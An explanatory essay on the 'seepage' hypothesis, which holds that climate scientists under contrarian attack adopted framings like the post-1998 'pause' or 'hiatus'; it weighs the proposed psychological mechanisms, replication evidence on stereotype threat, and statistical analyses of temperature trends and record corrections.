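# The seepage hypothesis: whether attacks from contrarians make scientists more defensive, in climate science and in AI assessment

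## What the seepage hypothesis says and where it came from

The seepage hypothesis is that scientists whose field is under sustained public attack may adopt some of their attackers' words and assumptions, even while publicly rebutting their arguments. The scientists may then sound less sure of their findings than the evidence warrants, possibly without intending or noticing it. Psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky, historian of science Naomi Oreskes and three colleagues proposed the idea in *Seepage*, a 2015 paper in *Global Environmental Change* that used climate science as its case. They argued that climate scientists had adopted the notion that global warming went into a "pause" or "hiatus" after 1998 from contrarians, the people and organisations that publicly dispute the field's mainstream findings.

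*Influence and seepage* (Lewandowsky, Pilditch and colleagues, 2019) describes several forerunners of the idea. James Hansen wrote in 2007 of scientists' "reticence" about the full implications of their findings, Risbey wrote in 2008 about their fear of looking alarmist, and Oreskes and three co-authors described in 2013 a tendency to "err on the side of least drama". These accounts all concerned scientists muting their own message. The 2015 paper added the claim that scientists also adopt part of their opponents' message.

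In a summary for the blog Shaping Tomorrow's World, also titled *Seepage*, Lewandowsky gave two criteria for recognising seepage. Scientists must have adopted assumptions or language that arose outside the scientific community or among a small set of dissenters, and these must depart from the field's earlier norms. Because conventions may also change as theory develops, he added that a departure counts as seepage only if the explicit reasoning or the evidence for it is weak or missing. Without this condition, almost any word that scientists picked up from ordinary speech might qualify. But somebody has to judge whether the reasons were good enough, and people who know the field well can disagree about that.

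A case can also meet both criteria without proving that public attack played a part. Readers can check the criteria against what scientists have published, but the claim is counterfactual. It holds that scientists take positions that, in the words of Lewandowsky and colleagues, "they would be less likely to take in the absence of outspoken public opposition". A badly chosen word can come in from outside without any pressure, perhaps because a journal editor liked a short title.

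The seepage hypothesis has a weak form and a strong form. In the weak form, according to Lewandowsky's summary, scientists adopt a frame that other people built for political purposes, meaning a choice of words that determines what a finding seems to be about. This can happen even when scientists are rebutting a claim. A climatologist who explains why the pause is no threat to greenhouse theory still tells readers that there was a pause. In the strong form, scientists interpret their data differently. They drop long-accepted practice and, for example, entertain the possibility that a short spell of slower warming challenges the fundamentals of greenhouse warming. *Climate Change Denial Is Also Impacting Scientists Themselves*, a magazine report in Pacific Standard, quotes the 2015 paper's bluntest version of the strong form, that "scientists came to doubt their own conclusions" and felt compelled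 to do more work to support them, even if that meant discarding accepted statistical standards.

The weak form is fairly easy to believe, and if it is true, the damage may be limited to a poor label and a misled public. The strong form would be a serious finding about how science works, but it needs much more evidence, because scientists can use the same vocabulary as contrarians without changing their analysis.

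Neither form is an accusation of bad faith. Lewandowsky and his co-authors call the process inadvertent. In the University of Bristol's press release, *How climate science denial affects the scientific community*, Lewandowsky praised climate scientists for their work under political pressure and described the error in the first person plural, as one "leading us to overstate uncertainty". In his summary, he also explicitly denied that the research on the pause was wrong. He wrote that all the articles had reinforced the reality of greenhouse warming, and that together they had taught climatologists a good deal about why warming speeds up and slows down from decade to decade. When Richard Betts of the UK Met Office objected to the paper, Lewandowsky replied in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, on Shaping Tomorrow's World, that their disagreement seemed to be mainly about semantics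 and the motives one imputes to scientists. He thought the disagreement still mattered, because a public that believes warming has paused is unlikely to support action against warming.

### Temperatures, trends and the year 1998

Researchers calculate global mean surface temperature from station readings. They subtract each station's own long-term average, typically over 30 years, from its readings, then average the differences across the world, weighting them by area. The result is expressed as tenths of a degree above or below a baseline. A trend is the slope of a straight line through a run of these yearly values, usually in °C per decade. Calculating it requires choosing a first year and a last year.

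The yearly values fluctuate partly because of internal variability, the changes that the climate system produces by itself as heat moves between ocean and air. The best-known source is El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and temporarily raises the global average. Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes (2016), in *The "Pause" in Global Warming*, give the usual rule of thumb that greenhouse warming becomes clear over 30 years or more, while over 10 to 20 years the rate rises and falls around the long-term trend.

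A very strong El Niño made 1998 much hotter than the years on either side. A hot year at the start of a temperature record lowers the measured trend, especially if the record is short. In an invented series, temperatures climb steadily at 0.17 °C per decade, roughly the real rate since 1970, except that the first year is raised by 0.2 °C. A least-squares line (the standard fit) through the first eight years is flat. Through fifteen years it slopes upward at 0.12 °C per decade, and through thirty years at about 0.16, although the underlying warming is the same throughout.

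The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988 to assess what researchers know about the climate. Its scientists write long chapters and a short Summary for Policymakers, and governments endorse the two in different ways (IPCC, 2024). Government delegates "approve" the summary by going through it line by line, in consultation with the scientists who drafted it, until they agree on the text. They only "accept" the chapters, as a comprehensive, objective and balanced view of the subject, without discussing individual lines. Governments can comment on drafts of the chapters, but the wording is more or less the scientists' own.

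### From a newspaper article to a defined term

In April 2006 the *Daily Telegraph* published *There IS a problem with global warming… it stopped in 1998*, an article by Bob Carter, who studied past climates at James Cook University in Australia. Its central claim was that global average temperature did not increase over the years 1998–2005, according to the official records of the University of East Anglia's climate researchers (quoted in Media Matters, 2006). That period contains eight yearly values, and the first, for 1998, is the outlier.

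Carter anticipated the objection that eight years is too short a period to judge, and replied that the people who make it still call the 28 years of warming from 1970 to 1998 dangerous and man-made. He added that the world had warmed at a similar pace between 1918 and 1940, before the greatest phase of industrialisation, and had cooled between 1940 and 1965, while emissions were growing fastest. The charge of inconsistency fails because greenhouse warming shows up over a span close to 28 years, and eight years is far too short. The older episodes are relevant to what causes warming, but they don't show that it had stopped.

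The claim spread anyway, and Lewandowsky and colleagues trace it through the media and into politics. They cite Google searches for "global warming stopped", which ran almost continuously from February 2008 and spiked before the climate conferences in Copenhagen in 2009 and Doha in 2012. In 2013 the topic reached the IPCC's fifth assessment report. The chapter *Evaluation of Climate Models* has a long box on the "hiatus", which it defines as the drop in the surface temperature trend over 1998–2012 compared with 1951–2012.

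The German government had objected to the word "hiatus" during the review. It said that dictionaries define a hiatus as a break or interruption, and that there had been no interruption, only a decrease in the warming trend. It called the term "strongly misleading" and wanted it removed from the whole report, but the word stayed. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2013) gives the two trends as 0.05 and 0.12 °C per decade, with a warning that trends from short records depend heavily on their first and last years. According to a footnote, the trend for the fifteen years starting in 1996 instead of 1998 is 0.14 °C per decade instead of 0.05. By 2014 researchers had published more than 40 articles on the pause, and two of the *Nature* journals had given it special issues. Five years later, Lewandowsky and colleagues put the number of articles above 200.

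Carter wrote that warming had stopped, but the IPCC's hiatus is a period in which the surface went on warming at less than half its pace since 1951. In the same box, the scientists noted that the 2000s were the warmest decade on record and that fifteen-year spells of this kind are common. The IPCC did not repeat Carter's claim, but it kept 1998 as a starting point and the idea that the years after it were a distinct event that needed a name and an explanation. Carter used "stopped" in his headline, not "pause" or "hiatus", and whether those two terms came from contrarians at all is disputed.

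### What has to be true

A sequence of dates from Carter to the IPCC cannot establish seepage, since one thing may follow another without coming from it. For the hypothesis to hold, five separate things have to be true, and good evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest. (Nothing ties the list to climate. It would serve for any field whose experts face charges of exaggeration, the assessment of AI included.)

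1. Some process must be able to work on scientists, who after all have training in handling uncertainty. Lewandowsky and colleagues propose three: the wish not to fit the stereotype of the alarmist, the mistaken belief that one's own view is a minority view, and the conviction that propaganda sways only other people. The 2016 article has a humbler candidate as well. A neighbour or a journalist asks "what about the pause?", and the scientist answers in the terms of the question.

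2. The frame must not fit the data. If surface warming did halt, or slowed in a way that earlier fluctuations had not, then "hiatus" is a description and it hardly matters who used it first. A lot depends on what one is asking. Writing on RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, Lewandowsky, Risbey and Oreskes (2015) distinguished whether warming had stopped, whether it had slowed against the long-term trend, and whether it had fallen behind the climate models. Their "no" was an answer only to whether it had stopped. Someone could agree with them about that and still think the slower years deserved study.

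3. The frame must have come from outside science, or from a few dissenters. If climatologists had long used such words for slow decades, contrarians cannot have supplied them.

4. What scientists wrote must have changed. The main exhibit here is an asymmetry. About fifteen years of unusually fast warming, up to around 2006, brought no rush of papers on "catastrophic" warming, whereas the slower years brought special issues. That is a change in how much attention scientists paid and in the words they used. The strong form needs a change in their methods or standards of proof too.

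5. No other explanation of the change may do as well. Climate scientists had reasons of their own to look hard at 1998–2012. In the IPCC chapter, 111 of 114 model runs warmed faster over those years than the observations did, a mismatch that modellers would want to understand with or without contrarians. Betts pointed to governments' growing interest in predictions for the coming decade. Lewandowsky granted the interest and denied that it had anything to do with seepage, but if it accounts for many of the papers then it has a great deal to do with it. On this last requirement the 2015 paper was at its thinnest: Lewandowsky and colleagues conceded four years later that it had offered only "circumstantial evidence" that contrarian rhetoric had amplified scientists' concern with the slowdown.

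## How public attack could change what scientists say

In 2015, Lewandowsky and his co-authors proposed three psychological processes through which public attacks could affect scientists, but they did not test any of them on climatologists. Inside Climate News reported in *Climate Denial Takes a Toll on Scientists—and Science* that they reviewed dozens of existing papers from psychology and the social sciences, and added one example from climate research. Most of the psychological research was on students and members of the public, so even a solid finding needs an argument for why it applies to scientists writing about their own results. The finding behind one of the three processes also looks much less solid now than it did in 2015.

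### Stereotype threat

Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson introduced stereotype threat in 1995 as the risk of confirming a bad stereotype about one's own group. They gave Black and white students a difficult verbal test. When they presented it as a measure of ability, Black students did worse than white students with similar earlier scores. The gap went away when they presented it as something else. Steven Spencer and colleagues reported the same pattern for women and mathematics in 1999. *Johns, Schmader, and Martens (2005) – a replication* (Phillips, 2021) describes their experiment, in which 30 women and 24 men in Michigan each took two hard tests. The researchers told them that men and women usually differ on one test and do equally well on the other. Men clearly outscored women only on the test that was said to show a difference.

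According to the summary on Shaping Tomorrow's World, climatologists who are stereotyped as alarmists would be expected to play down the threat of climate change to avoid seeming alarmist. The 2015 paper, as quoted in Pacific Standard, also predicts that scientists who keep hearing that their field is highly uncertain will "exaggerate their concern with uncertainty".

In the classic experiments on stereotype threat, reminding people of a stereotype lowered their scores, so they behaved more like the stereotype. If an "alarmist" stereotype worked the same way, it would make climatologists' statements more alarming. Seepage requires the opposite reaction, in which scientists act against the stereotype to prove it wrong.

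The original research offers some support for that reaction. According to the abstract quoted in Replication Index's *Hidden figures replication failures in the stereotype threat literature* (2017), Steele and Aronson found in their third study that presenting a test as a measure of ability brought the racial stereotype to Black participants' minds and motivated them not to conform to it. That response is much more like a climatologist softening a sentence than a low test score is, but it is a small part of a literature that became famous for test scores.

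The effect of stereotype threat on test scores has not replicated consistently, at least for women and mathematics. Phillips cites a 2012 review of 19 attempts to repeat Spencer's experiment, of which 55% found a significant effect. About half the data had been adjusted for participants' earlier maths grades, which can distort the comparison, and without those studies the success rate fell to 30%. *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores* (Flore, Mulder and Wicherts, 2018) found no effect among girls overall in Dutch high schools, and none that depended on how anxious the girls were about maths or how much they identified with it. *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat* (Dolan, 2019) reported that the pooled effects ranged "from negligible to small". Other researchers had argued that asking for students' gender after a test instead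 of before could, by itself, earn nearly 5,000 more American women a year credit for advanced calculus. *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment* (Inglis and O'Hagan, 2022) tested that change in a British school competition and found no sign of stereotype threat.

In the most recent test, a direct replication, research teams repeated one representative experiment eight times, with 1,502 participants and a plan fixed in advance (Stoevenbelt and colleagues, 2026, *Registered Replication Report*). In the original study, threatened women had scored 0.82 standard deviations lower, a large effect, but that result came from only 45 women. Among the 822 women in the replication, the difference was 0.006 standard deviations, or practically zero. Replication Index attributes the early studies' convincing results to publication bias. Several successful experiments in one article seem reliable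 because chance is unlikely to produce a false result several times in a row, but that reasoning fails if researchers publish only the experiments that worked.

Defenders of stereotype threat say that critics have wrongly focused on test scores. Murphy, a psychologist who has worked on the subject for more than 20 years, argues in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) that stereotype threat is the worry people experience when they think others will see them through a stereotype, and that lower scores are only one possible result. She thinks scores fall only when people are thinking about the stereotype, the stakes are high and the test is very hard. On an easy test, people may even do better than usual because they want to disprove the stereotype. She also cites a new meta-analysis in which the effect on women's maths scores has faded over the years,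 while the effect of racial stereotypes seems to persist. A large study of Black students is still under way.

In *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?*, Inzlicht (2026) asked in reply when the concept had stopped being about gaps in test results and become about "how people feel in uncomfortable rooms". The complaint is fair, but only Murphy's version is useful to the seepage hypothesis, because a climatologist can worry about being called an alarmist without taking a test. The failed replications therefore damage the hypothesis less than they seem to, and the early successes gave it little support.

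It is still unclear how scientists respond to this worry. They might write more cautiously, stop talking to journalists, or get angry and write more bluntly. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the replication, argues that stereotype threat theory has to specify in advance when a stereotype will impair performance. The seepage hypothesis likewise needs to specify in advance which scientists will soften their language, and when.

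Some critics doubt that climatologists have this worry. In *A key admission regarding climate memes*, a 2015 guest post on the climatologist Judith Curry's blog, the contrarian Andy West accepted that the process occurs, but "to a very modest degree", because alarmism carries little stigma among climate scientists and often brings rewards such as publication. He gave no measurements, and at least some climatologists say their own experience has been the opposite. But he is right that the process depends on how much being called alarmist hurts scientists, which the laboratory experiments did not measure.

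### Pluralistic ignorance

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group wrongly believe that their view is a minority view. Sandra Geiger, a psychologist, came across it as a doctoral student, when a conference speaker asked the audience what percentage of people were sceptical about climate change. Some guessed 30% and others 50%, but the real figure was about 5%.

Geiger and colleagues then surveyed more than 3,500 people in 11 countries, as the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* (2025). Participants said whether they thought humans were causing climate change and estimated how many of their compatriots agreed. In every country people underestimated the agreement, by 7.5% in Indonesia and by as much as 20.8% in Brazil. An Australian study had found something similar in 2013.

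The summary of the seepage hypothesis on Shaping Tomorrow's World suggests that if contrarians keep asserting in public that the IPCC exaggerates, scientists who disagree may wrongly conclude that they are in the minority and feel inhibited from speaking out. The 11-country survey shows that such misperceptions are common, but it did not measure what causes them.

West thinks the effect would require contrarians to have a constant and very effective presence in the world's media, which he says they lacked, especially in the years before scientists had acknowledged any pause. Lewandowsky and colleagues, however, cite research that finds contrarian claims overrepresented in the media. A bigger difficulty is that climatologists don't depend on the media to learn what other climatologists think. They meet at conferences, review each other's papers and read the IPCC's reports, so they could hardly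 believe that most of their colleagues reject greenhouse warming.

Pluralistic ignorance is more likely on smaller questions, such as wording, on which people have opinions that they rarely voice. Suppose that an IPCC author privately agreed with the German government that "hiatus" was a misleading word. Nobody votes on such things, so the author might easily have assumed that everyone else was happy with the word and let it pass. Even then, pluralistic ignorance would explain only why the word stayed in the text, not how it got there.

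Nathaniel Geiger and Janet Swim (2016) found in *Climate of Silence* that people who worried about climate change were less willing to discuss it when they underestimated how many others shared their worry, partly because they expected to seem less competent. Sandra Geiger's team told participants what people in their country really believed, but this did little to make them more willing to express an opinion, support climate policies or live more sustainably. Neither study involved climate scientists. A direct test would be to ask climatologists what they think of a disputed term such as "hiatus" and what they guess their colleagues think, then compare the answers.

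### The third-person effect

People tend to believe that persuasion works on others more than on themselves. According to the summary on Shaping Tomorrow's World, people are more affected by persuasive messages than they think, so scientists may be susceptible to contrarian arguments even when they know the arguments are false.

The inference depends on which of the two judgements is wrong. W. Phillips Davison, who named the effect, defined it as a tendency to overestimate the influence of mass communication on other people (quoted in *The first-person effect. A reconsideration of two meta-analyses*). Imagine someone who rates the influence of a newspaper campaign as 2 out of 5 for herself and 4 out of 5 for everyone else. If the true figure is 2 for everybody, she is right about herself and overestimates the influence on others. If it is 4 for everybody, she underestimates the influence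 on herself and so is off guard. The gap in her ratings is the same in both cases, but the seepage hypothesis depends on the second.

The tendency to think that media influence others more than oneself is well established. *Exposure to social bots amplifies perceptual biases and regulation propensity* (2023) describes it as "moderate but robust" for mass media. In that paper's experiment, participants rated the influence of automated social media accounts as stronger on others than on themselves, both before and after encountering accounts posing as humans. *When it affects me* (2026) gives the usual explanation that people see themselves as more discerning than the general public. A climatologist who thinks they judge contrarian claims about temperature trends better than the public does is probably correct.

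A different kind of experiment provides evidence that people are less immune to contrarian claims than they suppose. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) showed people who accepted climate science a series of claims about climate, some of them more than once, and asked how true they seemed. The participants generally found claims that agreed with climate science more believable, but repetition made contrarian claims seem truer to them by about as much as it did scientific ones.

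This is the best evidence for any of the three processes. Repetition affected people who disagreed with the claim, as Lewandowsky and his co-authors suppose it affects scientists. The participants were not climatologists, however, and someone who works with temperature records every day has much more evidence to weigh against a feeling of familiarity. The finding fits the weak form of seepage better than the strong one, since scientists who often hear "the pause" may start to use the phrase because it sounds normal, without believing that warming stopped.

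Scientists' beliefs about other people's gullibility can also change what they do, even when they judge their own susceptibility correctly. *Does a perceptual gap lead to actions against digital misinformation?* (2024), a study of medical students, distinguishes between believing that others are more easily influenced than oneself and acting on that belief. A climatologist who thinks the public has been misled about the pause has a good reason to write a paper explaining it. If many do so, journals will publish many papers about the pause, although nobody has changed their mind. This would be a deliberate response to public attack, whereas Lewandowsky and his co-authors describe seepage as inadvertent.

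### Loaded questions

Lewandowsky and colleagues added another mechanism, the loaded question, in their 2016 article. It works through scientists' commitment to explaining things and answering intellectual challenges, so it can affect them even if they are neither anxious nor mistaken about other people.

Two climatologists could use the same physics to answer the question "What about the 'pause' in warming?" One says that the oceans took up more heat during the pause. The other says that there was no pause, that warming always speeds up and slows down from decade to decade, and that heat going into the oceans explains the latest slow spell. The first reply is shorter and more polite, but it leaves the listener thinking that global warming paused.

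Lewandowsky and colleagues support this with research on framing. In one study they cite, people's support for a carbon charge depended heavily on whether it was called a "tax" or an "offset". They also point out that people tend not to notice frames, and that few know, for example, that Frank Luntz, a Republican strategist, recommended "climate change" over "global warming". However, the IPCC had "climate change" in its name from 1988, years before Luntz gave his advice, so a strategist may promote a phrase that scientists were already using for their own reasons.

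This is the easiest of the four routes to believe because it assumes so little. Most people have at some time answered a question whose premise they should have challenged. It also explains, as the other routes do not, how scientists come to use a particular word from the newspapers. But it explains only the weak form of the hypothesis. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest that accepting the frame "may in turn have subtly changed scientists' way of thinking". The framing studies offer little support for that further step, because they concern how the public reacts to policies, not how specialists analyse data.

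Scientists can answer an outside challenge without conceding anything to it. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that climatologists have successfully rebutted the claim that the sun or cosmic rays explain recent warming. In the University of Bristol's press release, Lewandowsky said it seemed reasonable to conclude that contrarian pressure had contributed to scientists "re-examining their own theory, data and models". Re-examining a theory is ordinary scientific work, and it is a fault only if the challenge did not merit the effort or if scientists accepted a false premise in the process.

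### Awareness as a remedy

Lewandowsky and his co-authors are optimistic that scientists can counter seepage. They write on Shaping Tomorrow's World that knowing about it is "half the battle", and they mention evidence that awareness of stereotype threat is enough to limit its harm. Judging by the phrase, their likely source is *Knowing Is Half the Battle* (Johns, Schmader and Martens, 2005), which tested whether teaching women about stereotype threat would protect their maths scores.

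Researchers gave statistics students 20 minutes for 30 problems from a graduate admission exam, and analysed the results of 75 women and 42 men, all white. One group heard that this was a problem-solving exercise. A second heard that it was a maths test for a study of gender differences. The third heard this too, along with a short explanation of stereotype threat and a suggestion to the women that any anxiety they felt might come from the stereotype and have nothing to do with their ability. Adjusted for earlier test scores, women correctly answered 58% of the problems they attempted in the first group, 36% in the second and 53% in the third. For men the figures were 53%, 64% and 56%. The explanation seemed to prevent most of the drop in women's scores.

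The result was already fragile in the original study. It weakened somewhat when Johns and colleagues included the 27 participants who were not white, and it fell just short of significance when they scored the test by the number of correct answers, corrected for guessing, instead of the share of attempted problems answered correctly. Stoevenbelt and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 and found no loss in threatened women's scores, so awareness had nothing to restore.

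Even if the 2005 result had held up, it would be a poor guide to seepage. The remedy was meant to let women blame their anxiety on a stereotype instead of taking it as proof that they were bad at maths, so that they could get on with the problems. Those problems had correct answers, whereas a climatologist who wonders whether a caveat is there because of the evidence or because of the contrarians has nothing similar to check against, and could overreact by deleting a caveat that the evidence supports. The 11-country survey also gives reason for caution, because telling people that they had misjudged public opinion did little to change what they were willing to say or do.

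A specific test would be more useful to scientists than general alertness. For instance, before giving a decade of unusually slow warming a special name, they could ask whether they would have named a decade of equally unusual fast warming. They don't need insight into their own motives to answer, and colleagues can check the answer.

### The symmetry objection

West's main point was that if outside ideas can seep into science, alarmist ones can too. He changed a few words in the 2015 paper's summary sentence about scientists stereotyped as alarmists, so that it said scientists stereotyped as "deniers" try to avoid seeming anti-science by playing down uncertainty. The new sentence is as plausible as the original. West also argued that Lewandowsky and Oreskes had unintentionally raised the possibility that the scientific consensus on dangerous warming was itself a social product.

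West also had his own explanation for why "pause" caught on. He argued that climate scientists had expected temperatures to keep rising, and the word let them accept the recent figures while still expecting warming to resume. On this account, they chose the word to defend their theory, not because contrarians had worn them down. West offered no evidence about what individual scientists were thinking, but his account fits their choice of word about as well as seepage does.

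The first part of the objection is correct. None of the four routes works in only one direction. People can fear either label, and they can wrongly believe that either side outnumbers them. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, repetition made scientific and contrarian claims more believable by about the same amount. A reporter who asks whether climate change caused last week's hurricane also builds a premise into the question.

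West's larger conclusion does not follow, because influence on the name scientists give to one decade of slow warming does not imply influence on the measurements and physics behind greenhouse warming. The objection is stronger against the strong form of seepage. Anyone who holds that public pressure made climatologists lower their standards in one direction has to explain why pressure from campaigners, funders and worried colleagues did not lower them in the other direction.

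The 2015 paper's answer, quoted in Pacific Standard, is that "there are no significant contrarian groups misrepresenting the science from the side of exaggeration". That invites argument about how many campaigners exaggerate and how significant they are. A better reply is that the direction of the pressure depends on which accusation harms scientists more. If a reputation for alarmism brings hostile emails, official investigations and a loss of credibility, while a reputation for excessive caution brings a few complaints, scientists will lean towards caution even if both accusations are equally common.

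That reply allows for cases that go the other way. After the earthquake at L'Aquila in Italy, prosecutors charged scientists with manslaughter for allegedly failing to warn the public. Lewandowsky mentions the case on Shaping Tomorrow's World to show the danger of leaving the public uninformed about risks, but it is also a case where scientists got into trouble for understating a risk. If scientists avoid whichever mistake would hurt them more, Italian seismologists should have become readier to warn afterwards. The balance may also differ among climate scientists. A young researcher whose career depends on colleagues may fear being called a "denier" more than being attacked by contrarians.

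An experiment could settle some of this. Researchers would give climatologists the same set of results and ask each to draft a paragraph for policymakers. Beforehand, one group would read an accusation that their field exaggerates, another an accusation that it plays down danger, and a third something neutral. Readers who did not know which group a paragraph came from would then score it for caution. The researchers would also have to find out in advance which accusation the participants considered more damaging, because otherwise they could explain any result afterwards by saying that the accusation that fit it was the more damaging one. If the paragraphs shifted away from whichever accusation their writers feared more, that would support the reply to West. If both accused groups wrote much the same as the neutral one, reading one accusation would not be enough to change what scientists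 write, and the case for seepage would have to rest on the effects of years of exposure, which are much harder to study.

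## Whether warming paused after 1998

The seepage hypothesis requires that "pause" was a poor description of the years after 1998. Whether it was depends on which of three claims the word stood for: that warming had stopped, that it had slowed, or that it had fallen behind what climate models projected. Lewandowsky, Cowtan and colleagues (2018), in *The 'pause' in global warming in historical context*, point out that researchers often failed to distinguish these claims, although temperatures can lag behind the models while warming continues at the same rate.

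Each claim needs its own test. Researchers compare the temperature trend after 1998 with zero to find out whether warming stopped, with the trend in earlier years to find out whether it slowed, and with the trends in model runs to find out whether it lagged behind the models.

### Did warming stop?

The usual test for a zero trend divides the slope of the fitted line by its standard error, which measures how far off the slope could be because of yearly ups and downs. With 15 yearly values, a ratio above about 2.16 rules out zero by the conventional standard, because chance would produce a ratio that far from zero less than 5% of the time if there were no trend. In their 2016 article, Lewandowsky and colleagues calculated ratios for 2000–2014 of 2.20 for NASA's temperature record and 1.70 for HadCRUT4, the record kept by the UK Met Office and the University of East Anglia. NASA's data therefore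 narrowly ruled out a halt and HadCRUT4 did not, although both lines sloped upward by similar amounts (0.08 and 0.07 °C per decade). One more year of data raised the HadCRUT4 ratio to 2.48.

A trend that fails this test has not necessarily stopped. The IPCC's estimate of 0.05 °C per decade for 1998–2012 had an uncertainty range of −0.05 to 0.15, as the Potsdam climate scientist Stefan Rahmstorf points out in RealClimate's *Debate in the noise* (2015). That range includes both zero and 0.12, the rate since 1951, so the estimate is compatible with a complete halt and with no slowdown at all.

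Trends of this length are often not statistically significant. In NASA's record, Lewandowsky and colleagues found six 15-year periods since 1970 without significant warming, ending in 1986, 1993, 1994, 1995, 2011 and 2012. Each time, adding later years made the warming significant again, so a contrarian could have announced a pause in 1995 on much the same evidence. *A fluctuation in surface temperature in historical context* (Risbey, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2018) found that during both slow spells it took up to 17 years of data to rule out a zero trend, whereas Carter had used eight.

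For a while, though, one major record did seem to support the claim. In early 2012, HadCRUT3, the Met Office's older record, showed a slightly negative trend since 1998, according to a 2018 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues. Some months later HadCRUT4 replaced it and the trend turned positive. According to Climate Lab Book's *Hiatuses in the rise of temperature*, HadCRUT3 also had 1998 as the warmest year because it missed much of the warming in the Arctic, while better records had 2005 and 2010 as warmer. A journalist who wrote in 2011 that there had been no warming since 1998 could have cited a respectable source. But Iselin Medhaug and Erich Fischer of ETH Zurich write in Sonnenseite's *What's left of the warming pause* that none of the five main records, as they stood in 2017, had a flat stretch of more than 12 years during the hiatus.

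### Temperatures disguised as farm output

Lewandowsky and colleagues also tried the claim on people who did not know it was about the climate. For their 2016 article, a survey firm recruited 25 economists with at least a master's degree, most with five or more years of professional experience. The economists saw a graph of global temperatures up to 2010, labelled "world agricultural output", and a statement by a "Mr. X", described as a prominent Australian critic of conventional economics. Mr. X said that growth in output had "stopped in 1998" and that 2010 was not significantly more productive than 1998. These were Carter's public statements about the climate with the subject changed.

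Of the 25 economists, 76% called the claim misleading and 68% said the data contradicted it. However, 36% thought the data confirmed it, and the group split almost evenly on whether it was compatible with the data in a narrow sense. If incompetence was ruled out, 64% agreed that the claim was fraudulent, but the group's average rating was not significantly different from neutral.

The disguise is a good idea because it removes the political associations of a temperature graph. But the economists judged whether growth had stopped, whereas the IPCC's hiatus was a slowdown. An economist could reject Mr. X's claim because output is still growing, and also think that recent growth has been disappointing. The graph also ended in 2010, a record year, so it left out 2011 and 2012, two relatively cool years that helped make the IPCC's trend so low. The test is therefore decent evidence against Carter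 but none against the IPCC. It would have been easy to ask another group of economists whether growth had slowed since 1998, and by how much.

An earlier experiment by Lewandowsky suggests how they might have answered. In 2011 he asked people without special training to extend a graph of temperatures that ended in 2009. They continued it upward, and did much the same when the graph supposedly showed a share price, so they did not see a halt. But the lines they drew rose less steeply than the long-term trend. Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge that people generally underestimate trends in this way, and suggest that this could make people overly sensitive to any slowing.

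### Gaps in the Arctic and buoys at sea

Short trends depend on differences of a few hundredths of a degree, so small faults in the temperature records can change them a lot. Two such faults made the warming after 1998 look slower than it was.

HadCRUT4 had readings for only about 85% of the globe, and much of the missing area was in the Arctic, which warms faster than anywhere else. Leaving a region out of an average amounts to assuming that it warms as fast as the rest. In 2014 Kevin Cowtan of the University of York and his colleague Robert Way estimated the missing temperatures from the nearest readings, using a statistical method called kriging. They tested the method by hiding known readings and checking how well it estimated them. For 2000–2014, the trend is 0.07 °C per decade in HadCRUT4 and 0.10 °C in Cowtan and Way's version. The missing 15% of the globe would have to warm at roughly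 0.27 °C per decade to explain the difference, which is fast but unsurprising if much of it is Arctic.

The other fault was in the ocean data. Ships usually measure water drawn in for cooling, which warms a little on the way, so they give slightly higher readings than drifting buoys. As buoys replaced ships, the average drifted downward even where the sea had not cooled. If ships read 0.12 °C too warm and the buoys' share of readings rose from 10% to 60% in fifteen years, this change alone would make the sea seem to cool by 0.06 °C, or 0.04 °C per decade, which is almost as large as the IPCC's warming trend for 1998–2012.

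In 2015, Thomas Karl and colleagues at NOAA, the US agency that keeps another of the main records, corrected for this and added land stations that their record had lacked. Rahmstorf reports in RealClimate that the changes more than doubled NOAA's trend for 1998–2012. Karl and colleagues concluded that their results did not support the idea of a slowdown. But Rahmstorf, who had long argued that the hiatus was just noise, thought the revision mattered little. NOAA's trend had been the lowest of the main records and was now in the middle. The whole change was well within the margin of error, so neither the old trend nor the new one was good evidence on whether warming had slowed.

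The Met Office had made similar corrections in 2012 with much less effect, a scientist from the HadCRUT4 team told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science. Risbey and colleagues classify the HadCRUT4 correction as only partial, which would explain at least some of the difference. The table combines their figures for coverage with the trends Lewandowsky and colleagues calculated in 2016.

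| Record | Share of globe covered | Correction for buoys | Trend 2000–2014 (°C per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HadCRUT4 | 85% | partial | 0.07 |
| NASA, before its mid-2015 update | 99% | none | 0.08 |
| Cowtan and Way | 100% | partial | 0.10 |
| NOAA, after Karl and colleagues | 91% | full | 0.11 |

While the IPCC was finishing its fifth report, the British record, HadCRUT4, and the two American records showed similar warming trends since 1998. Risbey and colleagues call this agreement illusory. The HadCRUT4 trend was too low mainly because of gaps in its coverage, and the American trends were too low because of the buoys.

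### Did warming slow?

The corrected trends were still below the long-term rate of about 0.17 °C per decade since 1970. Whether that counts as a slowdown depends partly on how much 15-year trends normally vary, so in 2016 Lewandowsky and colleagues calculated the trend for each of the 31 15-year windows from 1970–84 to 2000–14. In Cowtan and Way's data, the trend was 0.11 °C per decade for 1998–2012, the IPCC's hiatus, and 0.31 °C per decade for 1992–2006. The faster trend was more than twice as far from the long-term rate as the slower one (0.14 above, compared with 0.06 below).

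To compare all the windows, they converted each trend into a z-score by subtracting the average of the 31 trends and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the trends spread. If the average were 0.17 and the standard deviation 0.07 (an invented figure), the slow spell would score −0.9 and the fast one +2.0. They proposed that a pause was distinctive only if it lay further below the average than earlier spells had lain above it. The slow spell failed this test in three of the four records. In HadCRUT4 it narrowly passed, scoring −1.90 against 1.86 for the fast spell. They considered these two scores practically the same, and HadCRUT4 had the largest gaps of the four records.

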